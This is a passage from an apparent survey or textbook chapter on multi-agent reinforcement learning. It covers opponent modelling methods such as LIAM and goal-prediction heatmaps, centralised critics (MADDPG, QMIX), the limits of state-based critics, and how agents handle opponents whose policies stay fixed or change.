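Papoudakis and Albrecht then estimated how much each embedding revealed about which of the five training opponents was playing. Perfect identification would score ln 5, or about 1.61. At the end of an episode of a predator-prey game, the encoder with only the agent's trajectory scored 1.39, and the one with the opponent's record scored 0.85. In one of the communication games, the encoder with only the agent's trajectory scored lower, at 0.70 against 0.86. An agent's own experience can therefore reveal a good deal about its opponent.

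Identifying an opponent accurately did not always lead to higher returns, though. Grover and colleagues' method scored highest for identifying opponents in both games, but the design without the opponent's record had higher returns in over half of the comparisons. The benefit of an opponent model also depends on how the agent uses it. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, gave opponent models of varying accuracy to two planning algorithms in a strategy game. A tree search algorithm generally did better with a model than without one, even when the model was inaccurate. An algorithm that evolves a sequence of moves did worse with an inaccurate model than with none.

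A successor called LIAM, short for Local Information Agent Modelling, is simpler. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the penalty term and had the decoder reconstruct the opponent's observations as well as its actions. For an episode of H steps, the loss is

(1/H) Σₜ [(ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p(bₜ | zₜ)],

where oₜ is what the opponent observed, ôₜ is the reconstruction, and bₜ is the action that the opponent took. The encoder calculates zₜ from the agent's observations and actions up to that step.

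One of the test environments shows why the opponent's observations are useful to reconstruct. Two agents each have to walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages, but what the messages mean depends on which of ten policies the other agent follows. The agent most needs to know its own colour, which is part of the other agent's observation. After ten steps, LIAM reconstructed both this colour and the other agent's action with over 90% accuracy. In one episode, it scored red, green and blue roughly equally at first but scored blue highest by step 7, so the agent walked towards the blue landmark. LIAM then corrected its estimate to red based on the other agent's reactions to further messages, and the agent turned round.

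Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an agent that received the opponent's true observations and actions even when acting, and with one that had a memory but no opponent model. In all three test environments, LIAM's average return over five training runs was closer to the first agent's than to the second's. They also tried a variant that reconstructed only the agent's own next observation and action. In the colour game, this variant had a lower return than LIAM and the five other variants. This is good evidence that LIAM benefited from the opponent's data and not just from its memory of the episode.

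Papoudakis and colleagues state that LIAM requires the opponent's actions to affect what the agent observes. Otherwise, the encoder can only learn an average over the opponents it trained with. They evaluated LIAM against the same ten fixed policies used in training, so their results do not show how it performs against new ones. They left the study of opponents that try to deceive the model to future work.

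More importantly, LIAM still needs the opponent's observations and actions during training. In two of the three environments, the opponents observed the full state of the game, so the decoder learned to reconstruct it. If a designer records this data from stand-in opponents, how well the encoder works will depend on how closely they resemble the real ones.

### Predicting where an opponent is going

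The value of a prediction depends on what the agent could have worked out without it. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studies this with a game in which two agents compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each agent sees only the squares within a distance of 2 in "thick fog" or 5 in "thin fog", and cannot see through walls. One map has five pieces of food close together in the middle. The other, sparser map has seven pieces scattered behind walls. Both maps are symmetric, so two equally good players should each get half the food, a share the paper calls the game value.

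Their model takes up to 50 of the agent's own past observations and produces a heatmap, which gives each square a probability of being the opponent's next destination. The agent's decision network receives the heatmap as an extra layer on its map of the grid. During a game nobody tells the agent where the opponent is heading, so the training program creates the labels afterwards:

1. It records the opponent's rewards and the full state of the game at every step.
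2. It works backwards from the end of the game. Whenever the opponent ate something, that square becomes the correct destination for the steps leading up to it.
3. If the opponent ate nothing after a certain point, its final position is the label for the remaining steps.
4. It blurs each label slightly, so that a near miss costs less than a distant one, and trains the model to match the result.

The labels depend on the full state, which the agent never sees. Petran and Edelkamp also had to train the model beforehand on games between hand-written agents. When both networks started from scratch, the early heatmaps were close to noise, and the decision network learned to ignore them permanently.

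They trained the agents against a "greedy" opponent that goes for the nearest food it believes it can reach first. The baseline was the same decision network without the heatmap. In the runs reported here, the network learned from three rewards at a time before relying on its own estimate of the rest. On the sparse map, the agent with the model obtained 95% of the game value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, compared with 77% and 88% for the baseline. On the dense map, both agents came close to the full game value, because an agent that loses one piece of food there can quickly reach another.

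The baseline often failed to train when the network learned from only one reward at a time, but the agent with the model never collapsed. On the sparse map, one of the baseline's three runs in thick fog collapsed, and all three in thin fog finished at 37–46% of the game value.

Petran and Edelkamp then replaced the heatmap with zeros after training to test whether the agents were still using it. The table gives the agent's lead over the baseline, in pieces of food per game, for the sparse map and three-reward training.

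| Opponent | Fog | Lead with heatmap | Lead with heatmap blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (used in training) | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy (used in training) | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Goes to random food | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Goes to random food | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracks the agent | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracks the agent | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

In these runs, most of the lead depended on having the predicted heatmap during play, and blanking it hurt performance more in thick fog, where the agent could see less for itself. But after one-reward training, the agent stayed between 0.28 and 0.92 ahead of the baseline even without the heatmap. In that case, the model had mainly helped the decision network train properly.

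The last opponent in the table sees the whole grid and races to the food nearest the agent to keep the agent from getting it. The model gave almost no advantage against it. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a foraging opponent's destination is a fact about the environment that the agent cannot see, whereas a tracker's target is the agent itself, whose position the agent already knows. This suggests that goal prediction is least useful against the most directly hostile opponents, although the agents had not trained against this one.

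Several features of the experiment may exaggerate the model's benefit. The heatmap summarises a history that the baseline does not receive, so some of the model's lead may come from memory rather than knowledge about opponents. Unlike LIAM's comparisons, this experiment did not separate the two causes. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the lead, averaged over both kinds of training, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. The network had never received a blank heatmap in training, so part of the drop from blanking it may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. The opponent that picks food at random was new to the decision network, but the model had trained on games that included it. Each configuration had only three training runs, and some of the differences are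 no larger than the variation between runs.

### Different opponents with identical records

A better architecture cannot help an agent distinguish between opponents whose observed behavior is identical. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, for example, one opponent might always cooperate, while another plays grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting forever. An agent that has always cooperated sees both opponents cooperate in every round.

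If the agent now defects for ten rounds, it earns 50 against the unconditional cooperator. Against grim trigger, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. Ten more rounds of cooperation would have earned it 30 against either opponent.

The agent cannot learn from its record which choice is better. Both policies were certain to cooperate in every past round, so a thousand rounds of cooperation leave the odds between them unchanged. If the agent gives the unconditional cooperator probability p, defecting throughout earns 14 + 36p on average, which exceeds 30 only when p is above 4/9. The choice therefore depends entirely on what the agent assumed before play began. Access to everything the opponent observed and did would not help, because both policies would have produced the same observations and actions. An encoder like LIAM's could reconstruct these perfectly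 and still produce the same embedding for both opponents. The agent would need to read the opponent's policy itself, or have records of the opponent's games against a player who defected.

This difficulty did not arise in Papoudakis and Albrecht's own test on the prisoner's dilemma. Their agent had to distinguish an opponent that always defects from one that plays tit-for-tat, and these two act differently in the first round.

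*Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) analyses when a model can be expected to approach an opponent's true policy. If everything is visible and the opponent never changes, the agent can count how often the opponent takes each action in each situation. With hidden information, the agent may not know which situation the opponent was in, and Ganzfried reports that existing methods mis-model even unchanging opponents in small two-player games. Convergence to the true policy depends on identifiability, which means that different policies lead to different patterns in what the agent observes, and on visitation, which means that play keeps reaching the situations in which the opponent's choices would reveal its policy. An agent that always cooperates with a grim-trigger opponent violates visitation, because it never reaches a history in which the opponent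 would defect.

Similarly, suppose two poker players each hold a strong hand half the time. One bets with every strong hand and no others, while the other bets half the time regardless of its cards. An agent that folds to every bet never sees their cards and observes the same betting rate from both. It could learn the difference by calling some bets, at the risk of losing money.

If two opponents would produce the same observations and rewards whatever the agent did, mistaking one for the other does the agent no harm. *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) therefore aims for a weaker goal than recovering the opponent's true policy. With enough exploration, its main method arrives at a model that is "observationally equivalent" to the opponent, meaning that the agent could not distinguish the two by what it observes. The paper leaves to future research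 how to balance exploring with earning rewards and how to handle opponents that adapt.

Some agents explore deliberately. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot keeps an estimate of a person's strategy and steers their interaction towards moments when the person's choice will reveal the most about their goal. Albrecht and Stone warned that exploratory actions may change the behaviour the agent is trying to learn about, and that methods which calculate this risk in advance become intractable in complex settings.

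The reward an agent loses by testing an opponent can vary greatly with the opponent. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that defects once and then returns to cooperation earns 29 over ten rounds instead of 30. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so the same behaviour earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and even switching to permanent defection earns only 14. In poker, an unchanging opponent starts afresh with each hand, so the agent can test it repeatedly.

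## Using the global state during training

Centralised training with decentralised execution extends LIAM's approach from the opponent's record to the whole environment. The training program can use anything in the simulator, including the global state, but the trained agents act only on their own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) traces the idea to research on planning for teams. Amato knows of no formal definition, and includes any method whose agents learn from information they lack when acting.

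Many of these methods train each agent's policy with a critic, a network that estimates future reward. Training makes actions with high estimates more likely. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use information that the agent will never have.

### MADDPG

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced a centralised-critic method called MADDPG, which suits continuous actions such as forces and speeds. Agent i has a policy μᵢ, which turns its observation oᵢ into an action, and a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ). Here x contains all the agents' observations, and can include the rest of the state as well. Each agent has its own critic because the agents may have different rewards. Training repeats three steps:

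1. The program records every agent's observations, actions and rewards.
2. It fits critic i to the target rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′), where rᵢ is the reward that agent i received, x′ is the next set of observations, and each aⱼ′ is the action that agent j's policy would choose there.
3. It adjusts the parameters of μᵢ in the direction that raises Qᵢ, while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

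A small game from *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero et al., 2024) helps explain why the extra inputs make learning easier. One agent chooses cereal or pickles for breakfast, and the other chooses milk or vodka. Both receive 3 for cereal with milk, 1 for pickles with vodka, and 0 for the other combinations. If the second agent chooses milk with probability q, cereal is worth 3q to the first. A critic that takes only the first agent's choice as input has to track this value, which rises from 1.5 to 2.7 as q goes from 0.5 to 0.9. A critic that takes both choices as input learns that cereal with milk is worth 3, whatever q is.

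In longer games the critic's task still changes somewhat, because future rewards depend on how the other agents will act, so step 2 needs their policies as well as their past actions. The 2017 paper defends this as "not a particularly restrictive assumption" in simulation, and suggests that agents could otherwise learn to approximate the others' policies by observing their behaviour. Amato reports that few researchers still use MADDPG, but that centralised critics have become widespread.

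### QMIX

*QMIX* (2018) instead uses value factorisation, an approach for teams that share one reward. Each agent i has a network that estimates a value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for each of its actions aᵢ, where hᵢ is its history of observations and actions. A mixing network combines the values of the agents' chosen actions into one estimate for the team, Q_tot. Training fits Q_tot to the team's reward plus the estimated value of the next step, and the corrections pass back through the mixing network to every agent's network.

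The mixing network must never lower Q_tot when one agent's value rises. Designers ensure this by keeping its weights non-negative. For example, a code listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes their absolute values. The team then gets the highest Q_tot if each agent picks its own highest-valued action. With ten agents and five actions each, this means comparing 50 action values instead of nearly 10 million joint actions.

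Additional networks, called hypernetworks, take the global state as input and output the mixing network's weights. If the state went directly into the mixing network, an increase in any number describing the state could only raise Q_tot, which would make no sense for something like an enemy's health. With hypernetworks, the state can affect Q_tot in any way, while an increase in an agent's value can still only raise it.

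| Network | What it reads | Needed at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG critic, one per agent | All agents' observations and actions, and optionally the state | No |
| MADDPG policy | The agent's own observation | Yes |
| QMIX mixing network, with its hypernetworks | The agents' values and the global state | No |
| QMIX agent network | The agent's own history | Yes |

QMIX cannot represent every game. In the breakfast game, cereal is better than pickles with milk but worse with vodka. QMIX has to give one food the higher value for the first agent, and it then has to rate that food at least as high as the other with either drink. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) builds on QMIX, keeping its agent networks and state-reading hypernetworks while revisiting its restriction on the mixing network.

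### One owner or several

This scheme is easiest to justify for a team with one owner and a faithful simulator, such as the warehouse fleet. Once deployed, the robots need only their own sensors, so the objection that real participants would not have the global state does not apply. Their performance does depend on how closely the simulator resembles the warehouse.

The argument fails when rivals train separately. A trading firm using MADDPG to train against a competitor would need both the competitor's observations, for the critic, and its current policy, for step 2. As with LOLA, estimating that policy would require a record of the competitor's play. QMIX is even less suitable, since rivals have no shared reward to factorise. Amato says that the scheme fits cooperative problems most naturally, and that its use in competitive problems depends on what the agents can observe.

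If the firm trains against stand-in competitors instead, the critic will estimate how well each action works against those stand-ins. A single owner can face a related problem if it has no simulator and its agents must learn while deployed. Lyu and colleagues recommend separate critics that use only local information in such cases.

### What a centralised critic adds within a team

Even where the extra information is freely available, it may not improve what a team learns. Lyu and colleagues compared a centralised critic that reads every agent's history with separate critics that each read only one. They proved that, once both kinds are accurate, the separate critic's value is an average of the centralised critic's:

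Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ],

where h and a are the histories and actions of the whole team. Agent i's policy cannot respond to the other agents' private histories, so its updates average over them anyway. The expected update is therefore the same with either critic.

The Climb Game shows what this means for cooperation. Two agents each choose one of three actions and share these rewards:

| | Agent 1 plays A | Agent 1 plays B | Agent 1 plays C |
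|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents start by choosing at random, agent 1's average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 for A, −7.7 for B and 3.7 for C. Agent 2 also does best with C. A centralised critic can learn that the reward is 11 when both agents choose A, but each agent's update averages this with the −30 and the 0, so both agents still move towards C. In 50 runs of each method, the agents settled on C with either kind of critic and received a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both actions always learned to get the reward of 11.

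The centralised critic also makes individual updates noisier. Suppose the agents in the breakfast game choose at random. An accurate separate critic always values cereal at 1.5. A centralised critic values it at 3 when the other agent chooses milk and at 0 when it chooses vodka. These values also average 1.5, but they have a variance of 2.25. Lyu and colleagues proved that the variance of the update is never lower with a centralised critic than with separate critics.

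These proofs assume accurate critics, but real critics have to learn value estimates while the policies keep changing. This is often easier with a centralised critic, because it does not have to average over things it cannot observe. Designers therefore have to trade off errors in the critic against noise in the policy updates.

### When the critic sees only the true state

Many methods use a critic that takes the state and the agents' actions as input, but not the agents' histories. The state is accurate and usually much shorter than a history, but a critic without the histories cannot measure the value of gaining information.

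Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. An agent can guess, which earns 0.5 on average, or look first, for a penalty of 0.2, and then open the correct door, which earns 0.8. Looking first earns 0.3 more on average than guessing.

Looking changes the agent's history but not the state, which is the position of the prize. Before looking, the agent can only guess, and afterwards it is certain to earn 1. A critic that takes only the state as input must assign both situations the same value, V. By its estimates, an agent that looks loses 0.2 and is still in a situation worth V.

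How much this harms training depends on how often the agent already looks. Suppose it looks with probability p and always opens the correct door afterwards. The usual one-step training fits V to the next reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, and V settles at 0.5 + 0.3p. The critic's estimate is then V − 0.2, or 0.3 + 0.3p, for looking and 0.5 for guessing. If the agent looks half the time, the estimate for looking is 0.45 instead of its true value of 0.8, and training makes the agent look less often. The estimate for looking is higher than the one for guessing only if the agent already looks more than two thirds of the time.

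A critic that also takes the history as input avoids this. It assigns a value of 1 to the situation after looking, so looking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 however often the agent does it. In this example, the designer could also fix the problem by recording in the state whether the agent has looked.

Lyu and colleagues found the same problem in Dec-Tiger, a standard test. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and two agents can each open a door or listen. Listening has a reward of −2 and gives each agent a hint that is right 85% of the time. The agents receive 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, and −100 if they open different doors. For agents that listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, a state-only critic values listening at −18.175 wherever the tiger is. The true value of listening at the start is −16.175. If both agents have heard the tiger on the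 left twice, the probability that it is there is 99.9%, and opening the right-hand door earns 19.93 on average. Listening once more first would reduce this by only 2, but the critic still values listening at −18.175.

Lyu and colleagues proved that a state-only critic can bias the policy's updates. This bias has no upper limit, so the usual guarantee that learning converges to a local optimum no longer holds. A critic that uses both histories and the state avoids this bias, although in theory its updates are the noisiest of all.

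Lyu, Baisero and colleagues ran each kind of critic 20 times per task in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The combined critic did best in Dec-Tiger and in two grid tasks where agents have to work out what their teammates are doing. In Dec-Tiger, even the history-only critic clearly beat the state-only one. The 2024 paper recommends the combined critic for unfamiliar tasks. Amato says it remains unclear why this critic is often easier to train than a history-only one.

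The bias does little harm when agents do not need to gather or remember information. In most scenarios of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles between small armies, state-only critics performed best. Each unit observes everything within a certain range, and more distant units rarely affect what it should do. MADDPG's original test environments were fully observable, so the bias does not affect its published results either. The bias can also help by accident, as in a task where two agents could push a box to a nearby target for a reward of 10 or to a distant one for 100. The agents learned to reach the distant target only when trained with the state-only critic.

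QMIX uses the state more safely. Amato explains that the state supplements the agents' histories instead of replacing them, since each agent still chooses actions using values that depend on its own history. But in several methods in this family, the mixing weights depend only on the state, which limits the value functions these methods can represent.

### Benchmarks that agents can solve without looking

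If standard tests rarely require agents to gather information, good scores on them are weak evidence that agents can do so. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* with a task called the Prediction Game. At each step, each of four agents observes its two neighbours' previous actions, chooses its own action and predicts what the others will do. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are correct.

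Tessera and colleagues trained agents with and without memory. They also trained "blind" versions that received no observations, not even of their own past actions. They then replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that followed a fixed rule. The table gives the average scores over ten training runs.

| Agents | All four trained together | Two replaced by fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
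| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| With memory, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents did almost as well as the others because the agents had settled on shared patterns of action, which let them predict their partners without observing them. Even the agents that could observe their neighbours made little use of what they saw, and their scores roughly halved when the partners did not follow the pattern. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the fixed partners started each episode at a random point in their cycle of actions, so no agent could be sure of predicting their first move.

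Next, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside the fixed partners from the beginning. An agent had to observe its partners to find out where they were in their cycles and how long each action lasted, so no shared pattern could work. Agents with memory learned to track their partners, those without memory did worse, and the blind agents failed. The networks had always been able to use their observations, but the first version of the task had not required it.

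Three popular benchmarks gave mixed results:

- **Hanabi**, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own: agents relied heavily on their observations, but those without memory scored almost as well as those with it. The observations included the whole discard pile, which reduces the need to remember.
- **MABrax**, in which several agents control parts of one robot's body: agents without memory did better than those with it, and blind agents made some progress on several of the robots.
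- **SMAX**, run here with a revised version of the StarCraft battles that has random starting positions: agents with memory did much better, although their actions depended on their observations less than in Hanabi.

Tessera and colleagues' results suggest that a method can score well on some standard tests without learning to reason about other agents. They do not show that centralised critics cause agents to ignore observations, because all the agents tested were independent learners without centralised critics. Tessera and colleagues left centralised critics to future work.

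### How independent learners compare

An independent learner trains on its own observations, actions and rewards, so it does not need the information that a centralised critic uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that such learners cope with simple cooperative tasks but struggle in competitive or complex ones. The measured gap within teams is smaller than this suggests. Lyu and colleagues (2024) reported that independent learners and agents with a centralised history critic usually performed identically, including in StarCraft battles.

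When the centralised critic and the independent learners performed differently, the independent learners were often better. In Dec-Tiger, agents with the centralised critic stopped listening and learned to open the same door immediately, which earns −15 on average, while the independent learners found a better policy. In a game where agents chase a moving target, the centralised critic did worse than the independent learners once the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

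Amato's December 2024 review similarly finds that two widely used methods, MAPPO with its centralised critic and IPPO with its local one, typically perform about equally well on standard benchmarks. A version of MAPPO whose designers chose the relevant information for the critic by hand could do better than either. But IPPO's agents usually share a single network, which also requires central training. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a shared network learns from less data, while separate networks usually need more training but let each agent specialise in its role.

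Sharing rewards may matter more when the agents' interests differ. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023) compared populations whose agents shared rewards with populations whose agents learned separately and generated some of their own motivation. In results the paper calls preliminary, the reward-sharing populations did better in an environment with mixed motives, and the gap was smaller where motives did not conflict.

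The comparisons within teams are less favourable to independent learning than they first appear. Amato points out that independent learners usually run the same algorithm and update at the same time on data from the same games. Each uses only local information, but its partners adapt to it throughout training. A rival firm's agent would already be trained, by an unknown method and on different data.

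## Treating the opponent's behaviour as fixed

An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment. This is harmless if their policies never change, because a game against fixed opponents is equivalent to a single-agent learning problem.

### Averaging over the opponent's actions

Suppose the agent can see the state s, and the opponent chooses action b there with probability π₂(b | s). When the agent takes action a, the probability of moving to state s′ and the agent's expected reward are

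P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

R̄(s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b | s) R₁(s, a, b),

where both sums cover all the opponent's actions. The opponent's choices have become chance events in the environment, or "stationary noise", as Zhu and Lin put it in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025). For example, take an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates a quarter of the time, whatever happens. Cooperating earns the agent 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 per round on average, and defecting earns 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. The agent can learn to defect from its rewards alone, without knowing that there is an opponent.

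Because P̄ and R̄ stay constant, the agent faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of single-agent reinforcement learning, and the guarantees for that model apply. At least one best policy depends only on the current state and never randomises. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each state, converges to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks suitably. Other algorithms limit regret, the total reward lost compared with following the best policy. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* notes that regret over K episodes need only grow like √K, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on regret per episode falls to about a tenth with 100 times as many episodes.

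Some training methods make the assumption true by keeping opponents fixed while an agent learns. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) give each agent a growing collection of policies. Each round, the algorithm calculates how often each agent should use each of its policies, freezes these mixtures, trains a new best response for every agent against the others' mixtures, and adds the best responses to the collections. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) reports that methods of this kind consistently produced more robust policies than independent learning or centralised training did. The assumption may not hold when the agent meets an opponent whose policy can change.

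### What stays fixed

Researchers use "fixed" for several kinds of behaviour, and a method that copes with one may fail against another.

| What the opponent does | Example | What the agent can treat as constant |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a constant policy | Rock 45% of the time, paper 45% and scissors 10% | The action probabilities |
| Follows a fixed rule that reacts to history | Tit-for-tat | The rule |
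| Switches within a known set | Tit-for-tat for some rounds, then Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time | The set |
| Learns by a known rule | A naive learner with a known step size | The learning rule |
| Learns by an unknown rule | A rival's trading program, retrained every night by a secret method | Perhaps nothing |
| Reasons about the learner | A goalkeeper that predicts where the striker will shoot and moves there | At most, how the opponent reasons |

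*Anticipating Oblivious Opponents in Stochastic Games* (2024) illustrates the table's top two rows with nine rock-paper-scissors opponents. Three of them, including the one in the table, choose each move with a constant probability. The other six react to the previous round, for instance by mostly copying the agent's last move.

The averaging formulas still work for a rule that reacts to history if the state includes enough of that history. Against tit-for-tat, the agent's own last move is enough. Zhu and Lin prove more generally that if the opponent's rule uses only the last m rounds, some best response also needs only the last m rounds. (They call a policy "stationary" only if it ignores history, so tit-for-tat is not stationary in their paper.) But the number of states grows quickly with m. Each round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so ten rounds have 4¹⁰, or just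 over a million, possible histories.

In principle, this reduction also covers learning opponents. A learning algorithm is a rule that maps everything seen so far to the next action, so the agent could treat the entire history as the state. But the entire history never repeats, so the agent would visit each state only once and could not estimate the value of its actions there by trial and error. The reduction is still valid, but the agent cannot make use of it without knowing more about the opponent's rule.

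Finding the best response to an opponent drawn at random from a known set can also be hard, because the agent has to infer from play which opponent it faces. Suppose the opponent plays either rock forever or paper forever, with equal probability. An agent that ignores history treats it as playing each half the time, so its best response is paper, which earns 0.5 per round on average. An agent that watches one round can earn 1 in every later round. Zhu and Lin show that, in general, the best response to such a mixture may need unlimited memory and is computationally hard to find.

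*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) trains agents against opponents whose depth of reasoning is drawn at the start of each episode and stays constant until the episode ends. One version of the agent classifies the opponent and picks a ready-made policy to match. Another learns from rewards alone which policy to use at each step.

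### Five families of methods

Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort methods by how they deal with opponents that change.

| Family | Example | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Q-learning and fictitious play, which assume that nothing changes | The opponent changes after the agent has settled on a response |
| Forget | WoLF-PHC, which keeps updating its policy and adjusts how fast it learns | The opponent uses a different algorithm, so the proof of convergence no longer applies |
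| Respond to target opponents | Hidden-mode models, which track which of several known behaviours is in use | The opponent adopts a behaviour outside the set |
| Learn opponent models | MDP-CL, which builds a new model after each change | The opponent changes again before the model is ready, or reasons about the agent |
| Theory of mind | Level-k reasoning, which responds to an opponent that is itself responding to the agent | The assumed starting strategies are wrong, or the calculation is too large |

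Hernandez-Leal and colleagues illustrate the first failure with the opponent that cooperates a quarter of the time. Once the agent has learned to defect, the opponent switches to tit-for-tat. With the payoffs used here, the agent then earns 1 per round if it keeps defecting. If it switched to cooperating, it would earn 0 in the first round and 3 per round after that, because the opponent would cooperate in return.

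Treating an adapting opponent as fixed can still work. In fictitious play, each player does this, yet in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions the procedure converges to an equilibrium, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That result depends on both players using the same procedure.

MDP-CL detects changes in an opponent's strategy by comparing models learned at different times. The agent plays random actions for a set number of rounds, builds a model of how the opponent responds, and computes the best policy against it. While using this policy, it builds a second model from the new data. If the two models differ by more than a threshold, the agent discards both and returns to random play. Each detected change therefore requires another period of random play, and a threshold set too low would trigger false alarms. A related method, BPR+, stores old models so that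 it can recognise an opponent that returns to an earlier strategy.

Five of the seven entries for theory-of-mind methods in the survey's table assume an opponent that does not adapt, even though these methods seem best suited to changing opponents. They model how the opponent reasons and assume that this reasoning stays the same. The computation they need also grows quickly. For one well-known method, considering M models of the opponent at each of ℓ levels is comparable to solving on the order of M^ℓ single-agent planning problems, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels.

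### One switch in rock-paper-scissors

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives a simple example of what an agent can gain by noticing a change in its opponent's behaviour. The opponent plays rock in the first half of K games and paper in the second half. A win counts 1 and a loss −1.

| Agent's policy | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
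| Equilibrium (uniformly random) | 0 on average | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Always paper | K/2 | 0 | K/2 |
| Paper, then scissors soon after the switch | K/2 | Almost K/2 | Almost K |

Fictitious play does no better here than always playing paper. It chooses scissors over paper only when the opponent has played paper more than twice as often as rock. After K/2 games of rock, that would take more than K games of paper, but only K/2 remain. The agent therefore keeps playing paper, the best response to the opponent's earlier behaviour, until the match ends.

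An agent that counts only the last 30 games does much better. It changes to scissors once more than 20 of them are paper, which takes 21 games, so with K = 1,000 it earns about 979. But a short memory does worse against an opponent that mixes its actions. Against the constant policy of 45% rock, 45% paper and 10% scissors, always playing paper earns 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 per game. An agent that remembers only the last game and plays whatever would have beaten it earns about 0.12. The best memory length depends on how often the opponent changes its policy, which the agent does not know. An opponent that knew the agent's memory length could also time its changes to exploit it.

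Counting the opponent's moves also misses patterns in their order, even when the opponent's rule never changes. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation. The counts are equal, as if the opponent were playing the equilibrium, so fictitious play finds almost nothing to exploit. An agent that includes the previous game in its state can learn the pattern and then win every time.

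Whether an agent has done well also depends on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues measure regret against the best single policy in hindsight. In the example with one switch this is always playing paper, so an agent can have zero regret and still earn only half of what was available. (In games with many steps per episode, even this benchmark can take exponentially many episodes to match.)

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* uses a lower benchmark, the empirical Nash value, which is the most the agent could guarantee itself if the opponent were restricted to the policies it actually used. Against an opponent that might play either rock or paper, the best guarantee comes from playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, which earns an average of 1/3 per game against both. The benchmark over K games is K/3. The algorithm's shortfall from its benchmark grows at most like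 √(LK), where L is one plus the number of times the opponent changes policy. Compared with a fixed opponent, one change makes this bound about 1.4 times larger, and 99 changes make it ten times larger. If the opponent changes very often, a separate bound that grows like K^(2/3) is smaller and applies instead.

### Choosing a strategy while the opponent learns

An agent often practises against an opponent before choosing how to play a game that counts. If the opponent learns during practice, the agent's past wins overstate its chance of winning the next game. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) uses a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The opponent opens by taking two. If the agent also takes two, leaving four, it wins only if the opponent then makes a mistake, and the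 opponent becomes less likely to repeat that mistake each time it faces the position. Real programs have also learned during matches. Libratus, a poker program that Lyu and Xu cite, spent the time between sessions of a 120,000-hand match computing responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

Lyu and Xu calculated how much practice an agent needs. Let q be the lowest acceptable chance of winning the next game, Δ the amount by which a strategy initially exceeds it, and ε the acceptable risk of choosing a strategy that has already fallen below q. If the opponent is known never to change, the number of practice games needed is of the order of

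q(1 − q) log(1/ε) / Δ².

If the opponent may adapt, it rises to the order of

q(1 − q) / (εΔ²).

With q = 0.6, Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, these formulas give about 72 and 480 games, ignoring constant factors. The agent must play the larger number even if the opponent turns out not to adapt, because it cannot rule out adaptation in advance. The strategy's advantage also has to last through the practice games, so in this example its chance of winning could fall by no more than about 0.0002 per game. The agent must also stop practising at a moment the opponent cannot predict, so Lyu and Xu's method uses a secret random threshold.

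### Experiments with opponents that change

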